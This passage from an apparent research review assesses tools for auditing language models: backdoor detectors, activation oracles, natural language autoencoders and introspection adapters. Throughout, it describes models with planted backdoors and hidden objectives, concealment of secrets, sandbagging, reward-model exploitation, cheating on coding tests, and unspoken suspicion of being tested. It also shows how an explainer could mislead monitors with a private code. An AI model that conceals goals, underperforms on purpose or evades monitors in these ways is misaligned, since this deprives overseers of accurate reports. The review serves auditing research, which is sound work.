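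Some detectors also overfit in the ordinary way, by memorising their training examples. Three of the Perspecta team's early round 4 submissions did very well on the labelled networks and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the labelled networks but better on both hidden sets. The testers found no sign that teams had learned the contents of the hidden test set through repeated submissions, since scores on it were not much better than on the second hidden set.

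Transfer worked better in one set of game-playing networks. A backdoor detector developed for networks that steer an agent around lava had an AUROC of 0.99 on those networks, and 0.98 without adjustment on networks trained in randomised versions of the game. It examined how strongly each part of a network's input affected its decisions, on the theory that a backdoored agent is less averse to bad outcomes. That relationship between input and decisions may be more stable than the exact weights. But both tests used versions of one game, and Reese and colleagues conclude that moving a technique between areas such as images and language usually took substantial extra work.

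### Training settings that changed the results

Detectors were sensitive to how the testers had trained the target networks, including choices unrelated to the backdoor. One such choice was *adversarial training*, which exposes a network to slightly altered inputs so that it becomes harder to fool. A statistical search for likely causes linked it to detectors' scores in both an image round and a text round. In the image round, backdoored networks seemed slightly easier to detect when the number of adversarial training steps was at the middle setting than at the lowest or highest, though the reason is uncertain.

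The detectors' accuracy also depended on their own settings. The testers took a high-scoring detector from an object-detection round, retrained it with 128 different values of one setting at a time, and ran each version on 119 networks. About 10% of the detector's answers were wrong when they varied the learning rate, which controls how large each training adjustment is, compared with 5% to 6% when they varied the number or depth of its decision trees. They found no clear range of learning rates in which the detector was reliable. A second high-scoring detector was also most sensitive to its learning rate.

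This is a problem for retraining at scale, because developers must choose these settings again for the larger models. They normally do so by testing which settings work best on labelled examples, but with only 11 or 12 labelled models, they have few examples to test on.

### Weight analysis as the networks grew

Many TrojAI detectors were ordinary classifiers trained on summary statistics of networks' weights, such as the average, the spread and the largest values in each layer. One such detector had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven later rounds, and scored 0.72 and 0.75 in the other two. It was fast and needed no test inputs.

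With the dataset and the type of backdoor fixed, the detector's accuracy fell as the networks became larger. Reese and colleagues think backdoors are harder to detect in larger networks because many tiny weight changes can add up to a strong effect, while a small network needs larger changes to individual weights, which are easier to notice. They expect the problem to be worst when a large network has an easy task, since much of its capacity is then free.

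They also warn that size may not be the only cause of the decline. The networks compared also differed in design, and a larger network yields more statistics, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. More labels might therefore remove some of the decline. But as the language-model rounds show, labels are hardest to produce for the larger networks, where a detector would need more of them.

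Another difficulty is that two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. A detector can compare individual weights across networks that started training from the same pretrained model, because their neurons usually stay lined up. If the networks started from different random values, the same position in a matrix may have a different role in each.

One team dealt with this by sorting each matrix's weights by size before training the classifier. On image classifiers trained from random values, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one design and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. On networks from a round that used pretrained models, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, presumably because it discarded useful information about position. The right way to prepare the weights therefore depends on how the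 target was trained, even among networks of the same size.

The testers also looked for a more direct measure of how a backdoor uses a network's spare capacity. They recorded which neurons in a layer were on or off for each input, then compared the resulting patterns with an ideal in which each class uses its share of the available patterns equally. Their measure for one class in one layer is

D = Σ q log₂(q / p)

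where q is the share of that class's inputs that produce a given pattern, p is the share in the ideal case, and the sum runs over all the patterns. For example, a layer with three neurons has eight possible patterns, so each of two classes should use four of them, and p is ¼. A class that uses all four equally scores 0. One that uses only two of them equally scores 1, which indicates more unused capacity.

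The idea is that a backdoor gives the network more to represent, so D should be lower than in a clean network. But detecting a backdoor this way requires a clean version of the same network for comparison, which an auditor would seldom have for a large language model. Retraining a network from a new random start also changed D, with a standard deviation of about 0.46 on average, so smaller differences are hard to interpret. The experiments used tiny networks that classify dots on a plane.

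As the networks grew, the programme's most successful approach was *trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more computation than analysing weights, but it can produce the trigger as evidence. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and newer attacks are subtle.

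Some methods still worked in particular cases. In the April 2024 round, one team perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones by looking for text that a model had memorised unusually strongly. The hidden test set contained only 12 models, and the method assumes that a backdoor leaves a rare, memorised sequence. The method scored the suspect model's own predictions, so it did not depend on a detector trained on the weights of smaller networks.

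## Do models that read activations work beyond their training tasks?

A tool that reads activations, unlike one that reads weights, can be trained directly on a large model, so it doesn't have to generalize from small models to large ones. It still has to generalize to new subjects, because its training questions have known answers and are mostly about text, while auditors want to ask about things that nobody can check.

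### How an activation oracle is built

Pan and colleagues introduced the task of answering free-form questions about a model's activations in 2024, under the name *LatentQA*. They trained their reader on questions about a model's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Other researchers built similarly specialised readers, for example to describe a model's beliefs about its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted their activation oracles to handle questions very unlike those in training. An oracle works as follows:

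1. Run the target model on some text and record the residual stream at one or more tokens. For training, Karvonen and colleagues took activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
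4. Let the oracle finish its computation and write an answer.

The addition in the third step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation, v is the recorded one, and the bars mean length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the second layer, activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

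For the three open models, the oracle is the target model plus a LoRA adapter. With the adapter switched off, the same weights produce the activations, and with it switched on, they interpret them. The training set has a million examples:

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the recorded activations |
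| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to whether a review is positive |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | An answer in English, for example about the assistant's tone |

Context prediction is the easiest task to expand because its answers come from the text itself, while the other two tasks require someone to know something about the text or the prompt.

Each oracle was trained on its own base model, with base models ranging up to 70 billion parameters. The results are therefore evidence that retraining works on larger models, but they don't show that an oracle trained on a small model would work on a larger one.

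### How far the oracles generalised

Karvonen and colleagues first tested the oracles on seven classification datasets not used in training, with questions such as whether a headline is about China. The oracles clearly beat untrained copies of the same models, but the copies scored close to chance, perhaps only because they had not been trained on the prompt format.

A harder test used facts that did not appear in the text. The researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a sentence containing a person's name. The oracle had to read facts such as the person's favourite food from the activations. The researchers had shuffled these facts among the people, so the oracle could not infer them from a name's apparent nationality. On the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained reader and about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5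 it was 35%, but the choice of training tasks made no clear difference there.

The 14% figure is hard to judge because the fine-tuned models may not have represented the facts very robustly. They answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

Oracles did better with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues tried 12 combinations of model and test, and 10 had their best result with all three training tasks. In the other two, the full mixture was within the margin of error of the best. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they trained two oracles for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 examples each. The first oracle's training set had no context prediction, while 60% of the second's examples were context prediction. The second did better on most tests despite having fewer question-and-answer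 examples, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. The oracles also matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four tests that involved finding secrets or flaws planted in a model.

These are good results for tasks with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles' guesses are often wrong and come with no indication of confidence.

### Vague answers, confident errors and text inversion

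Other researchers had much less success when they tried the published oracles on safety-relevant questions in early 2026. Most of their tests used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as it worked through problems step by step. Of 77 answers about the model's reasoning, 49.4% were vague or generic, and so hard to prove wrong. Others were specific but false. When the model was solving a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described the letters in the word "banana". When asked to predict the answers to sums, the oracle kept giving 10 and 12, even when the true answer was −8,369.

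Correct answers can also mislead, because the oracle may have reached them by *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the text near an activation and answering from that. A model with access to the text could do the same. Six in ten of the oracle's training examples reward this skill. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about it, the oracle may have recovered the topic from the text and guessed the uncertainty.

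One way to check for this is to keep the text constant while changing what came before it. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in solutions both to complete problems and to problems missing a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified the missing fact. However, the model's activations may not have contained any information that a fact was missing, in which case the oracle could not have detected it.

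In another test, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. Excluding the cases that a language model could answer by reading the preceding text left about 5%.

Still, text inversion doesn't explain everything the oracle can do. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, its writing hardly changed. The oracle detected the steering, but a language model that read only the writing did not.

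An oracle can also mislead because it has its own knowledge and can draw its own conclusions. The Qwen oracles, for example, could discuss politically censored topics without receiving any activations, and sometimes revealed more than when they received them. In Anthropic's example, a target model represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An oracle could infer the conclusion from those clues and wrongly attribute it to the target.

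### A better training recipe

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They thought the system-prompt questions encouraged vagueness because the activations often didn't contain the answers. To create better questions, they had a language model split the target model's step-by-step reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations.

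They also replaced web text with the target's own writing for context prediction, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the injected activations. To measure the results, they built *AObench*, whose tests include predicting what answer the target would give if interrupted and telling apart identical text that follows different contexts. They adjusted the scores for guessing.

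The full recipe raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing only the system-prompt questions raised it to 0.310, and changing only the text for context prediction raised it to 0.274. The score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. At first the answers also contained more errors, apparently because specific claims are easier to get wrong, but later changes raised the score for avoiding such errors from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and say the main improvement is that the oracles are easier to use.

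They also argue that some earlier tests underestimated the oracles. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it gave "yes" a relatively higher score when "yes" was correct. This bias may not fully explain the earlier results, since the researchers who reported them also measured an AUROC of only 0.60, though the two tests used different models and prompts.

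Supplying more activations helped as well. On questions about why the target model was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The higher score beat the target model's own score from the full text, but the target model had not been given the oracle's training. When Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks as the oracle, using the preceding text in place of activations, it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this test only early in the project and don't treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle may add little for monitoring a model whose text is available, though it could still show what a particular activation contains.

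### Oracles that learn not to read

In all these experiments, the oracle was trained on an ordinary model. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might instead train an oracle on that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests this approach on 8-billion-parameter Qwen models that had each learned to conceal a secret word.

An oracle trained on the ordinary model could often recover the secret word from the activations. An oracle trained on the model with the secret was worse at recovering that word, but could still read others. When one model concealed both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model concealing "leaf" reported "moon" but not "leaf", and the reverse held for an oracle trained on a model concealing "moon".

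The information did reach the oracle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that linear probes could identify the word from the oracle's internal activations far more often than chance, but the oracle's output layer ranked the word low. Removing the fine-tuned weights from the oracle's middle layers partly restored its ability to report the word. The oracle's starting weights seem to have given it the tendency to conceal the word.

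This is a problem for retraining at scale, because a developer who repeats the method on a larger model may start from weights that already contain the behaviour under investigation. The failing oracles were usually confident, so a developer could not have relied on their uncertainty to detect the failures. For the same reason, taking several answers and keeping only those that agree might not help, although Bauer and colleagues found this very effective against ordinary errors. However, the experiments covered only five words and one base model, and the concealment was planted.

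### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), published in May 2026, do not need known answers. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and turns the description back into an activation.

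Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training from untouched copies was unstable and that the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore began with a warm-up in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and wrote what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The two parts learned from these summaries first. Training then repeated three steps:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation.
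2. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, and each description earns a higher reward the closer the result is to the original.
3. The verbaliser's weights change to make the better descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor's weights change to reduce its error.

All of this starts from another model's guesses about what an explanation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

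They measure reconstruction by the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The score is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then tested whether the NLAs' descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find in the activations. Scores on all five tests rose during training, sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on classification. Training therefore made the descriptions more informative, but a language model given the full text would probably also do well on every test, so the results don't show that an NLA reveals anything the text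 doesn't.

### What the autoencoders found in audits

The audits are better evidence of that. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt made it plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the data. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the training data confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

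They also read descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript, looking for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts contained such signs, and on seven of those ten the model's writing never expressed any suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions with Claude, the rate was 4%, or two conversations, both about designing evaluations. Making the evaluation prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 cases tested.

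Nobody knows what the model believed, so these rates are useful only for comparison. In one evaluation, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

In another test, an auditing agent with an NLA could identify a planted hidden objective without seeing the target model's training data. The NLA had started from the model with the hidden objective, so starting from a suspect model doesn't always create a blind spot like those in the secret-word experiments. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not the idea that connected them.

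NLAs also make many false statements. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, so it is unknown whether claims about the model's thinking are true more or less often.

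### Does good reconstruction mean a true explanation?

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that it does not. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "Russian" and "Korean" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a person reading the descriptions would be misled. In general, if AV is the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor and σ any reversible rewriting of texts, then

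(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means that the operation on its right happens first. The rewriting cancels out, so no reconstruction score can detect it.

This shows only that a private code is possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. But a plain English description can be false and still help reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a test that reverses one claim in a description and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In some cases, reversing a false claim made the reconstruction worse. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this happens because a word can point the reconstructor to the right region of activations while describing that region incorrectly.

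Two NLAs can reconstruct activations almost equally well yet differ greatly in how plausible their explanations are. Denamganaï reports that Zhang and Turner deliberately started an NLA with implausible explanations. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a standard NLA, but a judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard one. Reconstruction scores are also a poor guide for comparing NLAs trained on different target models. Of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' three NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores but did best on four of the five tests, though the training runs were not a controlled comparison.

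Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, using published NLAs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. A language model acting as judge received a description of one activation and up to nine short accounts of the conversation it came from. One account was true, and the others had one or two details changed. The judge's score is the share of false accounts it ranks below the true one. Because the judge might spot the true account from its wording alone, Denamganaï also measured a baseline with a description taken from another conversation, and calculated

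gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, which is about 12% of the possible improvement over the baseline. For Gemma, it was about 25%. A judge reading the conversation itself achieved 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from, so they conveyed the subject but few of the details.

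The NLA is not the only cause of this. A linear probe working directly from Qwen's activations gained 17% with the original wording of the true account, but only 5% (not statistically significant) with a paraphrase. Much of the detail may be absent from a single activation or hard to extract from it.

The NLA does seem to be at fault in another of Denamganaï's tests, where the task was to tell whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find the information in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and no judge reading them gained more than 8%. An activation oracle also fell short of the probe, although Denamganaï only asked it generically to describe the text and used a layer it had not been trained on.

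### Training longer, and training for accuracy

Training further for reconstruction could make the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked both reconstruction and usefulness over 500 training steps on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every test score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved maths problems and when a book had been written. They suggest that training replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more.

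The ability to tell whether a hint had influenced an answer also stopped improving after the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe results suggest the opposite, but they come from different models, so both could be right.

Their most encouraging result concerns information the target doesn't report when asked. They had the Qwen model guess a writer's age group, a writer's native language or a book's period, either from the text or from NLA descriptions of the activations it produced while reading the text. It guessed better from the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions can't have helped merely by reconstructing the text, because the model had the text itself in the other condition.

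But the test may not work on a more capable target. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, which leaves little hidden knowledge for an NLA to reveal. Bazzani and Mossing say that auditing such a model would require finding new attributes that it cannot report reliably. Test questions with known answers can therefore become scarcer as the target improves, even though the NLA needs none for training.

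They also reduced false statements by adding a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Using it only for 50 extra steps at the end made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little loss on other tests except at detecting artificially inserted concepts. The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, and it ignored claims about the model's internal state. This training corrects an NLA on claims an auditor could verify anyway, and may or may not make it more truthful about the rest.

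### Using a reader on a different model

There seems to be no published case of an activation reader trained on one model working unchanged on a larger one. The reader and its target can be different models. Karvonen and colleagues cite experiments by Costarelli and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) in which a language model interpreted another model's activations. But the reader may still need training on its target's activations, and Li and colleagues found that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

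An oracle can add a target's activation to its own only if the two have the same width. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gets around this with adapters, which require some retraining.

Models that read activations do transfer between versions of the same model, where size does not change. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles could interpret activations from fine-tuned models, though they had not been trained on any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions, though they did not study this carefully.

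The closest thing to a test across model sizes used only the reconstructor, which is half of an NLA. Denamganaï used the reconstructor from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's descriptions with true and false accounts. With the original wording, Qwen's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points less than Gemma's own. With paraphrased accounts, it gained 18 points more, because Gemma's reconstructor did worse than its baseline for reasons Denamganaï could not explain. A reconstructor takes text as input, so even a clear success would not have shown that a reader trained on the smaller model could interpret the larger one's activations.

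## Do tools trained on planted behaviours find behaviours nobody planted?

To train some interpretability tools, developers fine-tune hundreds or thousands of copies of a model, planting a different behaviour in each, and then train the tool to describe what each copy learned. The best of these tools can describe planted behaviours quite unlike those in their training data. There is much less evidence that they find behaviours nobody planted, and planted behaviours often seem unusually easy to read. The natural language autoencoder for Opus 4.6 helped explain an unplanted habit of switching languages, but its developers had not trained it on planted behaviours.

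### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced *diff interpretation tuning*. It produces a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it:

1. Choose a behaviour and write a short description of it.
2. Have a language model write conversations that show the behaviour, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on them.
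3. Repeat this for thousands of other behaviours.
4. Freeze all the copies and train one further adapter, which they share, so that each copy answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.

Training minimises

L(A) = −average of log p(yᵢ | qᵢ; M + Δᵢ + A)

where M is the base model, Δᵢ is the weight change that planted behaviour i, A is the shared adapter, qᵢ is the question and yᵢ is the correct description. The loss is low when every copy, with the adapter added, gives a high probability to the correct description of itself. Only A changes during training. The developer can then add A to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model and ask the question again.

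In the main test, each model had a favourite topic, such as the NBA, that it mentioned only after a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these models and kept 100 for testing. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the adapter's descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth, although the question did not include the code. Guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

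Goel and colleagues then trained a second adapter on models fine-tuned on invented news stories, to state the headline that the stories shared. It scored 4.22 on that task. But each adapter had learned to report only one kind of change. The hidden-topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, compared with 1.00 for asking those models without an adapter. The news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden-topic models, compared with 1.21 without an adapter.

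The method also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 codes right for any of the five base models. Goel and colleagues speculate that working backwards from a behaviour to the input that triggers it may be harder than naming the behaviour.

### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* uses the same objective with larger models and more varied training data. Its developers fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories. Some had backdoors or rare quirks, some played harmful or harmless roles, and others answered maths questions correctly only when given a password. Models in one category had a harmful behaviour hidden among harmless distractions. For most categories, the developers instructed the base model to show a behaviour, kept the responses that showed it, and fine-tuned a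 copy of the model on them. They also removed some obvious clues from the training data to make it harder for the adapter to rely on them.

A second stage of training discourages the adapter from making up behaviours. The adapter describes models not used in the first stage, and a judge scores each description from 1 to 10. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the adapter more likely to produce descriptions that scored at least 7 than ones that scored at least two points lower. Other pairs use the true description as the better answer and a description of an unrelated behaviour as the worse one.

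The developers' tests varied quite different things:

| What varied | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, with a new adapter for each size | Qwen, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Correct reports of new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% to 77.3% |
| Number of training categories, from one to seven | Qwen, 14 billion | Reports of familiar kinds rose from 20.5% to 64.4%; reports on AuditBench rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, then levelled off |
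| The kind of behaviour and how developers planted it | Llama, 70 billion | An auditing agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool |
| Whether the behaviour was new or already in the base model | An AuditBench model | Reports fell from 22% and 26% for two behaviours to 8% and 10% |
| One behaviour per model, or dozens serving one aim | Llama, 70 billion | The adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the aim |

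Only the first row is about size, and it shows that retraining at scale worked up to 14 billion parameters on the kinds of behaviour used in training. The other rows are about distribution shift. The second row is the clearest warning, because the 64.4% and the 10.0% come from the same size of model. A developer who tested only on new behaviours of familiar kinds would have greatly overestimated how well the adapter handles unfamiliar kinds.

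A larger model may help with unfamiliar behaviours too. The developers think scale is the main reason their adapters generalise better than Goel and colleagues' did, and adapters for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better on AuditBench than those for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, these models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Training data also mattered a good deal. Adding models that played harmless roles to the training data lowered the Llama adapters' average on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it taught the adapters to expect harmless behaviour.

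The fourth row may matter most for natural behaviours. A behaviour that arises in a model's main training is present in every fine-tuned copy, so an adapter trained on those copies could learn to treat it as normal. To simulate this, the developers started from a model with a planted behaviour, fine-tuned copies of it to show other behaviours, and trained the adapter to report only the added ones. The adapter still sometimes revealed the original behaviour, which the model had never reported without the adapter. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two behaviours, both planted.

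The model in the last row had learned to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, which scores answers during training. Without the adapter, it disclosed two of its behaviours. The adapter revealed 16, including one that was not in the training data and that the model had developed by generalising from the others. This is the closest the adapter came to finding an unplanted behaviour, though the behaviour followed from a planted aim. An auditor who saw only the list of 16 would still have had to work out what connected them.

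The adapter also helped detect a disguised attack, in which the developers trained nine models to comply with encoded harmful requests but otherwise behave normally. A summary of the adapter's answers, limited to five guesses, identified the lack of refusals in 57.8% of runs, though the adapter's answers never mentioned the codes.

False alarms are a serious weakness. The UK AI Security Institute built two models that deliberately did badly on tests, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from similar models without this behaviour. A single such answer is therefore only weak evidence. False reports were especially common when the developers applied the adapter to the base model, where it often described behaviours from the adapter's own training data.

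The adapter may mostly draw out information that the model could already nearly report. Adding one learned vector at a single layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more than doubled the rate of correct reports. If the adapter does work this way, that might explain why one adapter works on models trained in different ways, but the method could also miss behaviours that the model can't readily describe.

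### Reading only what fine-tuning changed

*LoRAcles* describes readers that take only the weights of a LoRA adapter as input, so making each training example takes much less compute than training a whole network. The developers train a small adapter on a few documents, then ask the reader questions about those documents. In one example from the dataset, the question is what a model learned, and the correct answer begins with practical advice on managing asthma. Because the answer comes from the documents, nobody has to invent a behaviour or check that the model shows it.

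The developers trained readers for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The readers improved smoothly as the training set grew to 100,000 adapters. They could also describe some backdoor triggers that depend on meaning, though such triggers may be easier to recover than an arbitrary code.

The *LoRAcle* documentation describes a version that reads changes to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. For each of seven types of weight matrix in each of 48 layers, a program extracts the 16 directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. This version receives the resulting 5,376 vectors in much the same way as an activation oracle receives activations.

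To check that the reader was using these vectors, its developer measured how well it predicted the correct answers for 181 fine-tuned models it hadn't been trained on. The average loss, where lower is better, was 1.80 with the right model's vectors, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another model's vectors. Another model's vectors raised the loss more than random ones did, so the reader must have been getting information from them. But the vectors have meaning only for the base model they came from, so while the method can be repeated on a larger model, a trained reader can't be used on one without changes.

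*LoRAcles* reports the best results yet on AuditBench, but scores there depend heavily on what counts as a success. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* reports that a reader for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got at least one of its six answers right for 48.2% of AuditBench models, but only 13.1% of its individual answers were right. An auditor would see all six answers without knowing which, if any, was correct. Grading against looser descriptions of the behaviours also inflates scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5. The published version of the reader is the one that scored highest on AuditBench during training, so its score there is probably somewhat too high.

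The LoRAcles paper acknowledges that its tools make things up and report only the most noticeable changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tuning. A behaviour nobody planted may be one of many small effects of broad training, so these tools could miss it.

### Why success on one kind of planted model may not carry over

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) designed *AuditBench* to test for this sort of failure. They planted 14 behaviours in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Planting each one in four ways produced 56 models. Half the models learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. Half imitated answers that revealed nothing, and the other half also learned from examples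 of confessions to avoid, using a method called KTO.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it and using one additional tool. The agent then makes ten guesses, and a run counts as a success if any of them is right. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and then on imitation, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO.

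In the most successful tool, another language model writes openings that the target continues as plain text. This tool raised the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, and the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest type of model. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents, so asking them to continue a document probably brings out what they learned. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations. On the hardest type, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

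Tools that read or change activations followed a similar pattern. On average, they raised success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with KTO. Someone who tested them only on the easiest models would have concluded that they help.

The agent can also fail to use helpful evidence from a tool. For example, sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. Misleading output can be worse than none if it draws the agent away from questions that would have worked. Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on 12 models that had all received the imitation training, which may have favoured tools suited to models trained that way.

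These results make the introspection adapter's lead look smaller. Its developers compared its 59% with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for continuing documents. If the two tests are comparable, the adapter is only about one point ahead of a method that doesn't require collecting labelled models.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones because of the way developers plant them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a planted behaviour. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning,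 even though the texts were unrelated to it.

One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When Minder and colleagues converted the average difference into words, the results included "culinary". When they added the difference to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions.

An agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even though it could question the models ten times as often. The traces remained readable even when the fine-tuned model was compared with a version from before chat training, so the narrow fine-tuning affected these activations more than all the chat training did.

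Minder and colleagues think overfitting causes the trace. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than that of comparable replacements elsewhere.

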